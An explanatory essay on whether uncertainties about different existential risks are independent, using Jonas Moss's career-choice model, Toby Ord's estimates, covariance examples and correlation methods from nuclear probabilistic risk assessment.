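# Are uncertainties about different existential risks independent? Recovery after collapse and other shared factors

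## The question and the model that raised it

An existential risk is a risk of an existential catastrophe: human extinction, or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. The most often discussed causes are advanced AI, pandemics (especially from engineered or escaped pathogens), nuclear war, climate change and asteroid impacts. Comparing these causes requires estimating a probability for each, and estimating the total risk requires combining those probabilities. The simplest way to combine them assumes that our uncertainty about one risk is independent of our uncertainty about another.

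In September 2022 a reader questioned that assumption in the comments under a short post about choosing a career. The reader suggested that many uncertainties affect several risks, and gave the example of the chance that humanity would recover after a collapse of civilisation. The post's author doubted that such shared uncertainties are common. Their exchange is only a few sentences long, but understanding it requires some vocabulary and a little mathematics.

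### Catastrophe, collapse and recovery

In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) sorts existential catastrophes by the kind of future that humanity can no longer escape. That future may be a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or a world where civilisation continues in a terrible form with little or no value (unrecoverable dystopia). "Existential catastrophe" therefore covers more than extinction, since people are still alive in the last two cases.

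From here on, collapse means the worldwide loss of industrial civilisation, with human survivors. Recovery means that the survivors' descendants regain advanced civilisation. *Existential catastrophe*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, requires an existential catastrophe to be both global and irreversible. A collapse is therefore not yet an existential catastrophe, and if people later reverse it, it is only a global catastrophe in the entry's terms.

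A comparison from Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons*, retold in Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*, shows how much recovery matters. Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. If the remaining 1% could eventually rebuild, the step from 99% to 100% is far worse than the step from peace to 99%, because only the last 1% of deaths ends humanity's whole future. But if the survivors could never rebuild, the war that kills 99% comes close to being as bad as the one that kills everyone. Ord described a similar case to the Los Angeles Review of Books, in which a catastrophe brings down civilisation and also damages the environment so badly that recovery is impossible.

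A civilisation that recovers from collapse may still not flourish. A reader of *Fruit picking as an existential risk*, a forum post about the resources that a first industrial civilisation uses up, distinguished the probability of recovering from the probability of flourishing after recovery. In this reader's view, depleted resources mainly threaten recovery. A civilisation that has rebuilt its tools has overcome that obstacle, though it may face another catastrophe.

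Philosophers still disagree about how to define existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves surveys the options, including whether to define it ex post (by how things in fact turn out) or ex ante (by the prospects at the time), and whether an ex ante definition should measure lost potential or lost expected value. The choice affects whether a collapse counts as an existential catastrophe. Suppose survivors have a one in ten chance of rebuilding. The collapse may already count on an ex ante definition, since most of the expected future is gone. On an ex post definition, it depends on whether their descendants ever rebuild.

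### Probability, expected value and covariance

Total risk is the probability that at least one existential catastrophe occurs in a given period. Ord puts it very roughly at one in six for the next 100 years (AlterNet, *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance*, 2020).

The probability of an existential catastrophe is a degree of belief, which is a number for how strongly a person expects the event given what they know. It can't be a frequency because there is no record of past existential catastrophes to count. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, for example, describes Ord's figures as his personal estimates and quotes his warning that they are there to show the right order of magnitude.

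People can also be unsure what probability to give a risk. Someone may think the risk from AI is 0.5 if a certain technical problem is hard and 0.1 if it is easy, but have no idea which it is. If they consider the two equally likely, their overall probability is the average, 0.3. The dispute over independence is mainly about uncertainty over facts like this one, rather than about the size of the risk once the fact is known.

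Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In a forum comment under *How much would I personally have to reduce X-risk*, one reader compared a career in malaria prevention that saves 20,000 lives for certain with a career on existential risk that saves 25 billion lives with probability p. The second career saves 25 billion times p lives in expectation, which is more than 20,000 if p is above 8 in 10 million.

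Covariance measures whether two uncertain quantities tend to be high together. It is the average, over all the possibilities, of the product of their deviations from their means. If two risks are each equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, both have a mean of 0.2. Their covariance is 0.01 if they are always high together or low together, and zero if they are independent. The average of their product is 0.05 in the first case and 0.04, the product of their means, in the second. The covariance is the difference between the average of the product and the product of the means, so a calculation that only multiplies the means leaves it out.

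### Moss's model of career choice

Jonas Moss, a statistician at BI Norwegian Business School, posted *A model about the effect of total existential risk on career choice* on the EA Forum on 10 September 2022. He argued that a person should work on the existential risk where their work lowers total risk the most, which may not be the one where their work looks most effective in isolation.

The model has a list of causes, and cause i ends the world with probability p_i. A person who spends a whole career on cause k lowers its probability from p_k to p_k − d_k and leaves the others alone. There are two outcomes, in that the world survives or it does not, and it makes no difference which cause ended it. If survival has a value of 1 and the end of the world a value of 0, the expected value of a career is simply the probability of survival that goes with it. Moss treats the causes as independent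 events, so the probability of surviving all of them is a product:

(1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_n)

A career on cause k changes one factor of this product, from 1 − p_k to 1 − p_k + d_k. To see how much that helps, divide the new product by the old one. All the other factors cancel, and what remains is

(1 − p_k + d_k) / (1 − p_k) = 1 + d_k / (1 − p_k)

The best career is therefore the one with the highest d_k / (1 − p_k). A large reduction d_k helps. Less obviously, a large initial risk p_k also helps, because it makes the divisor small.

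Moss's example has three independent risks, any of which would end the world, with probabilities of 0.9 for AI, 0.1 for biological risk and 0.01 for asteroids. The probabilities can add up to more than 1 (here 1.01) because more than one of the events can happen. The chance of surviving all three is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.99, or 0.0891. The table shows the effect of reducing each risk in turn by one percentage point.

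| Risk reduced by 0.01 | Probability before | Chance of survival after | Gain in survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.90 | 0.09801 | 0.00891 |
| Biological risk | 0.10 | 0.09009 | 0.00099 |
| Asteroids | 0.01 | 0.09000 | 0.00090 |

Reducing AI risk by one percentage point is worth 9 times as much as reducing biological risk by the same amount, and 9.9 times as much as reducing asteroid risk. Biological risk would therefore be the better choice only for someone more than 9 times as good at reducing it as at reducing AI risk. For asteroid risk, they would have to be more than 9.9 times as good. This is because preventing a pandemic saves the world only if AI does not end it anyway, which in this example happens one time in ten. Preventing an AI catastrophe saves the world whenever neither a pandemic nor an asteroid ends it, which happens about nine times in ten.

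The imaginary person in the post is equally good at deflecting asteroids and stopping viruses that escape from laboratories, but much less good at AI safety. If each risk is considered in isolation, biology and asteroids tie for first place. Under the model, the biology career is better than the asteroid career by a factor of 1.1 (0.99 divided by 0.9), and the AI career also ranks above the asteroid career, despite the person's weakness at AI safety.

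A single career makes a tiny difference in absolute terms. One commenter asked what a "probability reduction" of 5 × 10⁻⁸ could mean, and Moss answered that it is the amount subtracted from p_k. If the AI risk is 0.9, a reduction of that size would multiply the chance of survival by 1.0000005. Moss conceded that such a number is hard to tell from 1 and suggested looking only at the part after the 1. Dropping the 1 doesn't change how careers rank, because the absolute gain is d_k / (1 − p_k) times the original chance of survival, which is the same whichever career the person picks.

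The result is so dramatic because of the 0.9. If the total risk is one in six, as Ord estimates, no single cause can have a probability above one in six. The divisor 1 − p_k then lies between 5/6 and 1, so the correction can favour one cause over another by a factor of at most 1.2. The amounts a given person could achieve in two fields may easily differ by more than that. Moss's rule still holds, and it matters to people who think one risk is very likely, but for someone with Ord's numbers it seldom changes the ranking that the plain reductions d_k would give.

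The model assumes that work on one risk never raises or lowers another, and that all surviving worlds are equally good. It also does not account for timing, so a catastrophe in ten years counts the same as one in ninety. These simplifications are reasonable for a short post, and the reader objected to something else.

### When the probabilities are themselves uncertain

Moss then allowed for uncertainty about both p_k and d_k. For example, work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend) might either solve the problem completely or achieve nothing. In that case, d_k would usually be zero and very occasionally equal p_k, rather than being a small, certain amount.

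According to Moss this changes little. One replaces each quantity with its mean and chooses the career with the highest

E(d_k) / (1 − E(p_k))

where E stands for the expected value. Take a person who has a one in a million chance of removing an AI risk of 0.9 altogether. The expected reduction is 0.9 in a million, and the rule treats it exactly like a certain reduction of that size.

For the result to hold, Moss required that for any two different causes j and k, p_j is independent of both p_k and d_k, and d_j is independent of d_k. Within a single cause, p_k and d_k can depend on each other, as they do in the all-or-nothing case, where the size of the reduction depends directly on the size of the risk. The result still holds because p_k and d_k enter the formula as a sum, 1 − p_k + d_k, and the mean of a sum is the sum of the means whether or not its terms are independent.

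Products behave differently, and the chance of survival is a product of a factor for AI, a factor for biological risk, and so on. If the factors are related, the mean of their product may not equal the product of their means. With two risks, the error is exactly the covariance between p_1 and p_2. With three or more, Moss's conditions on pairs are too weak to guarantee equality, although his later remark that everything else has to be independent suggests that he had a stronger requirement in mind.

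So the model assumes both that the catastrophes are independent events and that a person's uncertainties about their probabilities are independent. The comments are about the second assumption.

### The objection about recovery

A reader who claimed to be much worse at mathematics than the average user of LessWrong, another discussion site, asked what j and k stood for. The reader then asked whether it was reasonable to assume that the uncertainties of existential risks are independent, since many uncertainties seemed to be shared across risk types, "such as chance of recovery after civilisations collapse".

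A pandemic or nuclear war that kills most people, but not all, is an existential catastrophe only if the survivors' descendants fail to recover. Anyone estimating both risks therefore has to judge how likely recovery is in each case. If recovery turns out to be harder than they thought, both estimates should go up.

Moss first explained that the letters are indices for the causes. He then partly conceded the point: "Maybe the uncertainties shouldn't be independent, but often they will." For example, he thought uncertainty about how likely "doom" is from AI is probably unrelated to uncertainty about how likely it is from pandemics.

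Neither the reader nor Moss offered evidence, and they were discussing slightly different things. The reader named a shared factor, an unknown that affects the size of several risks, while Moss named a pair of risks. Moss could be right about AI and pandemics and the reader about pandemics and nuclear war, if recovery matters a great deal after a war or a pandemic but hardly at all after AI systems have taken permanent control. Moss's "often" is also too weak for his formula, which requires every pair of causes on the list to be independent. A single related pair makes the formula inexact, by an amount that depends on how strongly the two are related and how large they are.

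Some of the disagreement may be about what "doom" means. The post uses extinction and the world ending interchangeably. If Moss meant only extinction, his model does not count survivors who never rebuild as a catastrophe, and the chance of recovery matters only to the extent that people without industry are more likely to die out later. If he also meant permanent collapse, the chance of recovery affects the probability of every catastrophe that works through collapse. Moss did not say which he meant, and the reader did not ask.

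## Three things that may or may not be independent

Moss's model assumes that the catastrophes are independent of each other and that our uncertainties about them are too. The mistakes made by the people who estimate the risks may or may not also be independent, a question neither Moss nor the reader mentioned. Two risks can be independent in one of these three senses and dependent in another, so each sense needs its own test.

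### Catastrophes, beliefs and errors

To test whether two catastrophes are independent events, imagine someone who knows every underlying probability, such as how likely a dangerous virus is to escape from a laboratory and how likely a nuclear crisis is to end in war. Now tell this person that a nuclear war has happened. If they should think a catastrophic pandemic has become more likely, perhaps because the war has destroyed the hospitals, there is event dependence. If the news should make no difference, the chance of both catastrophes is the product of their separate chances,

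P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

and this equation is the usual definition of independent events.

Real people do not know the underlying probabilities, and their uncertainty about them can be correlated across risks. Suppose a completely reliable source tells us the true probability of a pandemic catastrophe, and it is higher than we thought. No catastrophe has happened, and only our information has changed. If we should now also raise our estimate for nuclear war, our uncertainty about the two risks is correlated.

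Whether errors in estimates of two risks are related depends on who is making the estimates. To test this for a group of forecasters, one would compare their estimates of both risks with the true probabilities and check whether those who are too high on one tend to be too high on the other. Forecasters' own descriptions of their uncertainty can't answer the question, because someone with a gloomy temperament might overestimate both risks while sincerely believing that the two are unrelated. Nobody knows the true probabilities of existential risks, so any evidence about forecasters' errors has to be indirect.

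When we rely on one forecaster's estimates, the forecaster's errors can make our uncertainties about two risks correlated, even if nothing in the world connects the risks. Suppose a forecaster puts two risks at 8% each. We know that this forecaster either always reports half the true probability or always reports double, but we do not know which. The true probabilities are then either both 16% or both 4%. If we find these equally likely, our estimate for each risk should be 10%, and our uncertainties about the two are perfectly correlated.

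For an estimator who draws the right conclusions from the evidence, correlated uncertainty and correlated errors are the same. Each error is the true probability minus the estimate, and each estimate is the mean of the estimator's distribution for that probability, so the average product of two errors is the covariance of the two probabilities. Correlated uncertainty and correlated errors differ when people misjudge how much their estimates have in common. For example, an analyst may use one doubtful assumption in two estimates and then report the two as independent.

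### A good world and a bad world

Events can be independent in every possible world while our beliefs about their probabilities are correlated. Suppose we think the world is equally likely to be good or bad. In the good world, risks A and B each have a probability of 0%, so the chance of both is also 0%. In the bad world, each has a probability of 20% and neither affects the other, so the chance of both is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. In each world, the chance of both is the product of the separate chances, so someone who knew which world they lived in would learn nothing about B from finding out whether A happened.

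We do not know which world we are in, so we put each risk at 10%, the average of 0% in the good world and 20% in the bad one. If A then happens, we must be in the bad world. Our probability for that world rises from 50% to 100%, and our probability for B rises from 10% to 20%. Our estimate for B rises only because we have learned which world we are in, not because A affects B.

Before anything happens, our probability that both A and B will occur is the average of 0% and 4%, which is 2%. Multiplying 10% by 10% would give only 1%. The difference, 0.01, is the covariance of the two probabilities.

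The probability of B given A is meaningful even if A is human extinction and nobody is left to learn from it. A milder version of A, such as a pandemic that came close to disaster, could also be evidence that the world is bad. The absence of a catastrophe is weaker evidence that the world is not bad. If the period passes without A, the probability of the bad world falls from 50% to about 44%, and the probability of B falls from 10% to 8.9%.

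Event dependence can produce the same figures as the example with the two worlds, even when nobody is uncertain about any probability. Suppose everyone knows that a nuclear war has a 10% probability, and that a catastrophic pandemic has a probability of 20% if the war happens and 8.9% if it does not. The overall probability of the pandemic is then also 10%. There is a 2% chance of both catastrophes, an 82% chance of neither, and an 8% chance of each happening alone.

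The two cases have the same possible outcomes with the same probabilities, but they differ in what happens if someone prevents A. If diplomats rule out the war, the pandemic risk falls from 10% to 8.9%, because the war would have made a pandemic more likely. In the other example, a person who removes risk A by their own efforts learns nothing about which world they live in, so B stays at 10%. Anyone who wants to reduce two risks that tend to go together therefore needs to know why they do.

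### Independence in pairs and in larger groups

An example shows why the conditions on pairs in *A model about the effect of total existential risk on career choice* are not enough for three or more causes.

Suppose the probability of surviving each of three causes is either 0.5 or 0.9. Two separate fair coin tosses set the probabilities for causes 1 and 2. The probability for cause 3 is 0.9 if the other two are equal and 0.5 if they differ. That leaves four possible worlds, each with a probability of one quarter.

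| World | Surviving cause 1 | Surviving cause 2 | Surviving cause 3 | Surviving all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.225 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.225 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.225 |

Any two of the causes are independent. If we learn that the figure for cause 1 is 0.9, we are in world 1 or world 2, and the figure for cause 3 is still equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5. The same is true for every other pair, so all the covariances are zero. But if we learn the figures for two of the causes, we know the figure for the remaining one.

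Each survival probability has a mean of 0.7, and multiplying the means gives 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.343. The true chance of surviving all three is the average of the last column, 0.351, which is 0.008 higher. If cause 3 instead had a survival probability of 0.5 when the other two are equal and 0.9 when they differ, the true chance would be 0.335, which is 0.008 lower than the product of the means.

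The multiplication requires mutual independence, which means that knowing any number of the quantities gives no information about the rest. Five causes form 10 pairs, but independence must hold within all 26 groups of two or more.

The example is artificial, and it is hard to think of a real mechanism that makes one risk small exactly when two others are both large or both small. An unknown that pushes several risks in the same direction, as the difficulty of recovery might, gives each pair of those risks a positive covariance. Checking the pairs will therefore probably reveal most of the shared factors that matter in practice, but it does not prove that the formula is exact.

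### Common-cause failure and shared data in nuclear safety

Engineers who assess nuclear power plants deal with both event dependence and correlated uncertainty, and have separate names for them. Their main tool is probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident down into basic events, such as a valve failing to open, and calculates how often they would combine to damage the reactor core.

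These calculations start from a premise much like Moss's. According to *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification* (Choi, 2017), analysts treat the basic events as independent and assume that putting mean values through the model gives a mean result. Choi lists common-cause failures and correlated data as two challenges to this premise.

A common-cause failure happens when a single cause disables several components, which matters in nuclear plants because they rely on redundancy. If each of two pumps fails once in a thousand demands, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. If one maintenance mistake can disable both pumps, they may fail together far more often. This is event dependence, and it would exist even if engineers knew every failure rate perfectly.

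When staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) judge how serious a fault in one component is, they also adjust the probability of a common-cause failure, because the same deficiency could have affected the redundant components. This adjustment has often contributed a good deal to the result. *On the definition of common-cause failures*, a technical note in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, calls these failures major contributors to the risk from nuclear plants but adds that they have no standard definition.

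Reactor analysts treat failures as independent, with few exceptions. Moon and Jung list three in *A Quantification Method using Monte Carlo Sampling*: human failures, common-cause failures and the correlated failures that an earthquake can cause.

Whether two failures are independent can depend on what we hold fixed. A report for the NRC examines the probability that two or more components fail in an earthquake of a given size, and why it may differ from what it would be if the failures were independent. If we know only that there has been an earthquake, two failures may go together because a strong earthquake makes both likely, as the bad world did for A and B. Once we also know the earthquake's size, any remaining link has to come from something else, such as two pumps on the same floor shaking in the same way.

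Estimates of failure rates can also be correlated because they rest on the same data, which is usually called the state-of-knowledge correlation. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) traces its account of the problem to a 1981 paper by Apostolakis and Kaplan. An analyst usually estimates the failure rate of one pump from experience with all similar pumps, then uses the same data for every other pump of that type in the plant. If the data make the estimate too low for one pump, it is too low for all of them. The pumps may still fail independently of each other, because the correlation is in what the analyst knows about their failure rates.

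Drouin and colleagues warn against confusing this with common-cause failure. The two problems affect different groups of components. A common-cause group might contain the pumps in one system, while the group that shares data might contain all pumps of that type in the plant. Correcting for one problem does not correct for the other, so the model should include both.

Analysts usually run the model many thousands of times, each time drawing a possible failure rate at random from the range that the data allow. If they make a separate draw for each pump, they treat their uncertainties about the pumps as independent. To account for the correlation that shared data create, they make one draw per run and use it for all the pumps in the group.

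If the estimates for pandemics and nuclear war both use the same judgement about recovery, the reader's example is like two pumps whose estimates use the same failure rate. Moss's example of AI and pandemics is closer to a pump and a valve whose failure rates are estimated from separate data.

### Why the mean of a square exceeds the square of the mean

The effect of using the same uncertain number twice follows from the definition of variance, the average squared distance of a quantity from its mean. Let X be the unknown failure probability of a valve. Then

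Var(X) = E[(X − E[X])²]

Multiplying out the square gives

Var(X) = E[X²] − 2(E[X])² + (E[X])² = E[X²] − (E[X])²

and therefore

E[X²] = (E[X])² + Var(X)

If a system fails only when two such valves both fail, and both have the same unknown failure probability X, the probability of system failure is E[X²]. Multiplying the two means gives (E[X])², which is too low by the variance of X. In the example with the good and the bad world, X was 0 or 0.2, with a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01, so the chance of both catastrophes was 0.02 instead of 0.01.

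Drouin and colleagues give an example with two motor-operated valves. The mean failure probability of each is 0.0015, and the average of its square is 6 in a million. An analyst who ignores the shared data would square the mean and get about 2.3 in a million, which underestimates the system's failure probability by a factor of about 2.7. The analyst would also be far too confident in that estimate, because its variance is too low by a factor of about 50.

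A full reactor model contains so many combinations of failures that analysts discard those with frequencies below some threshold, such as one in a billion per year. If they calculate the frequencies without the correlation, they may also discard combinations they should have kept.

### How large the effect is in practice

The effect is usually small for a whole reactor. In several sample models, it raised the estimated frequency of core damage by less than 10%, according to *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), a guide from EPRI, an electricity industry research institute. Choi attributes this partly to the large number of different contributors to core damage, since combinations of components with shared data make up only a small part of the total. Plants also collect their own data on particular components, so fewer components share a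 data source. EPRI adds that models already include common-cause failures, which often affect the same combinations and tend to add more to the result than shared data do.

How much the correlation matters depends on how uncertain the failure rates are. Analysts often describe this uncertainty with an error factor, the ratio of the 95th percentile estimate to the median. An error factor of 10 means there is a 5% chance that the true rate is more than ten times the median. The table gives EPRI's approximate limits for keeping the correlation's effect on total risk below 10%.

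| Error factor | Largest share of total risk from pairs with shared data | Largest share from groups of three with shared data |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18% | 3% |
| 5 | 8% | 1% |
| 10 | 2% | much less than 1% |

These limits fall quickly because the correction grows very fast with the error factor. If the failure rate has a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, then E[X²] is e^(σ²) times (E[X])², where σ = ln(error factor)/1.645. This multiplier is about 1.6 for an error factor of 3, 7 for an error factor of 10 and 286 for an error factor of 50.

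The last of these figures appears in a real analysis, *A Sensitivity Analysis of Interfacing Systems LOCA Frequency* (Kim, Park and Jang, 2014). The paper examines a possible accident in South Korean reactors in which valves fail and high-pressure coolant breaks into pipes built for low pressure. The most likely route is for two identical valves in a row to rupture. Existing assessments had treated the uncertainties about the two valves as independent and estimated a frequency of about 1.8 in a billion per year. With one shared failure rate and an error factor of 50, the estimate rose to about 5 in ten million per year, 286 times as high.

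The correction was much smaller when Kim and colleagues repeated the calculation with a newer database. This database describes the failure rate by a gamma distribution, which has a less extreme upper tail, and the frequency rose by a factor of only 4.3. The error factor was still 18.8, and a lognormal distribution with that error factor would have raised the frequency by a factor of about 24. So the correction depends heavily on the assumed chance of very high failure rates, for which there is usually the least data. The choice of database mattered even more than the correlation, since the newer data gave a frequency about 1,400 times lower than the old data before any correction.

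A factor in the hundreds is possible only because the probabilities are so small. A probability X is at most 1, so X² is at most X, and E[X²] is at most E[X]. For two risks with the same unknown probability, the chance of both is therefore at most 1/E[X] times the product of their means. If each risk has a mean of 10%, the limit is a factor of ten, compared with the factor of two in the example of the good and bad worlds. Reaching the limit would require being certain that the true probability is either 0 or 1.

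Correlation can still matter when probabilities are large. Kubo, Tanaka and Ishikawa (2024), in *Quantification of risk dilution induced by correlation parameters*, simulated a boiling-water reactor that loses its electrical power, and varied the assumed correlations among the uncertainties of the events that follow. The probability of core damage, given the loss of power, ranged from 0.27 to 0.47, and the average time until core damage ranged from 7.1 to 8.7 hours. Differences of this size would probably matter to a regulator. The result covers one accident sequence, and the correlations need not come from shared failure data, so it does not contradict the small effects that EPRI reports for whole plants.

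The reasons the effect is usually small in reactors do not apply well to existential risk. A reactor model has many contributors, while most lists of existential risks have a handful of large ones. Plant operators can replace shared data with records of their own components, but no such records exist for existential catastrophes. Estimates of these risks can also differ by factors of ten or more, and the reactor corrections become large in that range.

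Positive correlation can also raise or lower the final probability, depending on whether the outcome requires several failures or only one. A reactor core usually suffers damage only when several safeguards fail together, so positively correlated uncertainty about them makes an accident more likely than the product of their individual failure probabilities. A single existential catastrophe is enough to end humanity's prospects, so if two are more likely to occur in the same possible worlds, the probability that at least one occurs is lower than if they were independent.

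## How dependence changes the total risk

Correlation can lower the total risk because of the way probabilities add up. For two catastrophes A and B,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

where "A or B" includes the case in which both occur. Adding P(A) to P(B) counts the worlds with both catastrophes twice, so we have to subtract them once. If P(A) and P(B) stay fixed, anything that makes the two coincide more often lowers the chance of at least one by the same amount.

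In the example of the good and the bad world, shared uncertainty raises the chance of both catastrophes from 1% to 2% and therefore lowers the chance of at least one from 19% to 18%. The expected number of catastrophes is 0.2 either way, but correlation makes them more likely to occur together, which also makes it more likely that neither occurs.

| How two 10% risks are related | Both occur | At least one occurs |
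|---|---|---|
| Never together | 0% | 20% |
| Independent | 1% | 19% |
| Good world or bad world | 2% | 18% |
| Always together | 10% | 10% |

Someone who wants humanity to survive should therefore prefer correlated risks to independent ones, provided that each risk is the same size in both cases. But if we discover that two risks share a cause, and the discovery also raises our estimate of each, the total risk may well go up.

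### Limits that hold under any dependence

For any number of risks, the total risk is at least as large as the largest single risk, because whenever that catastrophe occurs, at least one catastrophe has occurred. The total is at most the sum of all the risks (or 1, if the sum is more than 1), because a world with three catastrophes is counted three times in the sum but only once in the total.

The total risk equals the sum of the individual risks if no two catastrophes occur together. It equals the largest individual risk if the other catastrophes occur only in worlds where the most likely one also occurs.

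Shared uncertainty seldom brings the total close to the lower limit. If the catastrophes are independent within each possible world, two 10% risks give a total of 10% only if both are certain in some worlds and impossible in all the others. The upper limit is easier to reach. If two worlds are equally likely, and A has a probability of 20% in the first and zero in the second, while B has the reverse, they never occur together and the total is 20%.

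### Ord's estimates

Ord's table in *The precipice* gives his estimate of the chance that each of several sources will lead to an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* discusses most of the entries.

| Source | Ord's estimate (2020) |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 |
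| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural risks together | 1 in 10,000 |

Anthropogenic risks are those that people create. Ord's "other" category covers dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments.

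The largest entry is 10% and the sum is 19%, so the total must lie between those figures however the risks depend on each other. If the risks were independent, the total would be 17.8%. Ord's own total is one in six, or 16.7%.

Ord's total is slightly below the independent figure, as we would expect if he thinks the risks are positively correlated. If the world were equally likely to have none of these risks or to have each of them at twice Ord's figure, the total would be 16.8%, almost exactly his one in six. But the match is probably a coincidence, because Ord's numbers are too rough to reveal a difference of one percentage point. Ord warns in his caption that "each could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". Under independence, tripling the AI risk alone would raise the total to 36%, and cutting it to a third would lower the total to 12%. *Some thoughts* suggests that even a factor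 of 3 is too narrow for some of the risks.

The figures also depend on what each entry means. Humanity can go extinct only once, so if the 1 in 10 for AI is the chance that AI is what destroys humanity's potential, the entries describe mutually exclusive outcomes and the total is their sum, 19%. The calculation that assumes independence instead treats each entry as the chance that the source would cause an existential catastrophe if no other source did so first. For risks this small, the choice of meaning changes the total by little more than one percentage point.

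The estimates date from 2020. In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judged that climate risk was falling and that the risk of nuclear war had risen after Russia invaded Ukraine. These changes hardly affect the limits, because if the nuclear risk tripled and the climate risk vanished, the sum would rise by only a tenth of a percentage point.

### How Ord treats correlation

*Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of reading notes on Ord's book, quotes his view that we should "expect some positive correlation between most pairs of risks". According to the notes, he also recommends testing conclusions about several risks by assuming first that the risks are independent, then that they are fully correlated, then that they are fully anti-correlated, and checking whether the conclusion changes.

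We can try the test on his own table. The total is 17.8% if the risks are independent, 10% if they coincide as much as possible and 19% if they never coincide. The claim that existential risk this century is at least one in ten holds under all three assumptions. So does the claim that AI will more likely than not have caused an existential catastrophe if one occurs. The probability of that is 56% if the risks are independent, 100% if they coincide as much as possible and 53% if they never coincide. A claim that the total is above 15% would fail, but only under a degree of correlation that hardly anyone believes in.

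The notes raise the questions of whether anyone can reliably estimate correlations between risks and whether Ord is justified in expecting positive ones. Ord's test partly avoids the first problem because it needs no estimate of the correlation. But if a conclusion holds under independence and fails under full correlation, the test can't settle it, and we need to know roughly how strong the correlation is.

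When risks are small, dependence between them can change the total by only a small amount. In a forum discussion of a paper by Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, Elga agreed that the paper's counterintuitive result about several risks makes very little difference when all of them are very close to zero, and added that Ord says the same in Appendix D of his book. The commenter he was answering thought 10% was already low enough for this to hold. The total for two independent risks is one percentage point below their sum if each risk is 10%, and one in a million below it if each is 1 in 1,000.

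Risk can also depend on how much there is to lose, which total risk does not measure. *Total existential risk*, an EA Forum entry, follows Ord in noting that some risks may be more likely in worlds with high potential. AI may both endanger humanity and bring it closer to its potential, but total risk includes only the danger.

### Defence in depth

A single existential catastrophe may itself require several failures, as damage to a reactor core usually does. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. Response stops it from becoming global. Resilience keeps some people alive and lets them recover well enough for humanity to survive in the long run. A risk causes extinction only if it gets through all three, so its probability is

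p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that it gets past prevention, g the chance that it then gets past response, and e the chance that it then gets past resilience.

Only two defences work against some risks. People might deflect a large asteroid or store food for the years after it hits, but they can do little to keep the damage local, so g is close to 1. Resilience may also fail in different ways after two nuclear wars. In one of the paper's examples, a false alarm starts a war and the nuclear winter makes the Earth uninhabitable. In another, a conventional war escalates, civilisation never recovers, and a later catastrophe that an advanced society could easily have avoided kills the survivors.

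Since g and e are conditional on the earlier failures, the product is exact for anyone who knows the three probabilities. Someone who is uncertain about them and multiplies their means can get the wrong answer. Suppose each layer has a 10% chance of failing if the world is well governed and a 30% chance if it is badly governed, and the two are equally likely. The mean for each layer is 20%, and the product of the means is 0.8%. But the chance that all three layers fail is 0.1% in the well-governed world and 2.7% in the badly governed one, so the true probability of extinction is the average of these, 1.4%.

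Now suppose that two risks face the same three layers, and that they are independent once we know how well the world is governed.

| Method | Each risk | At least one occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the mean for each layer | 0.80% | 1.59% |
| Allow for the layers failing together, but treat the two risks as independent | 1.40% | 2.78% |
| Allow for both | 1.40% | 2.76% |

Bad governance makes the layers more likely to fail together, which adds about 1.2 percentage points to the total risk. It also makes the two risks more likely to coincide, which subtracts less than 0.02 percentage points. In this example, correlation within each risk raises the total about 70 times as much as correlation between the risks lowers it.

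How people arrive at their estimates therefore matters. Someone who directly judges how likely a pandemic is to destroy humanity may already have allowed for a world in which everything fails at once. Someone who estimates a probability for each stage and multiplies them has allowed for this only if the later estimates take into account what the earlier failures would reveal about the world. Ord also describes risks in terms of origin, scaling and endgame, but according to the reading notes he gives no concrete guidance on estimating the probability of each stage.

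Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out interactions between layers and between risks, not all of which would be harmful. In their example, traffic restrictions during a pandemic might slow research on a treatment but might also make it harder for a malicious group to carry out an attack. They do discuss conditions that weaken several layers at once, such as bad global governance or a regional war that hinders cooperation.

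There is some evidence that the same resilience layer protects against different risks. *No Place to Hide* (2026) reviews which parts of the world could best withstand nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, pandemics, large cyberattacks and several other disasters. Geographic isolation, self-sufficiency in food, good government and decentralised supply help against many of them, so a world that lacks these advantages is more exposed to most of the disasters. But some of the advantages conflict with each other, and no place is resilient to everything, so the risks share this layer only partly.

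### Catastrophes that combine

The risks discussed so far could occur together, but none made another worse. *Compound existential risk*, another EA Forum entry, defines the term as an existential risk that arises from two or more distinct events, none of which has to be an existential risk by itself.

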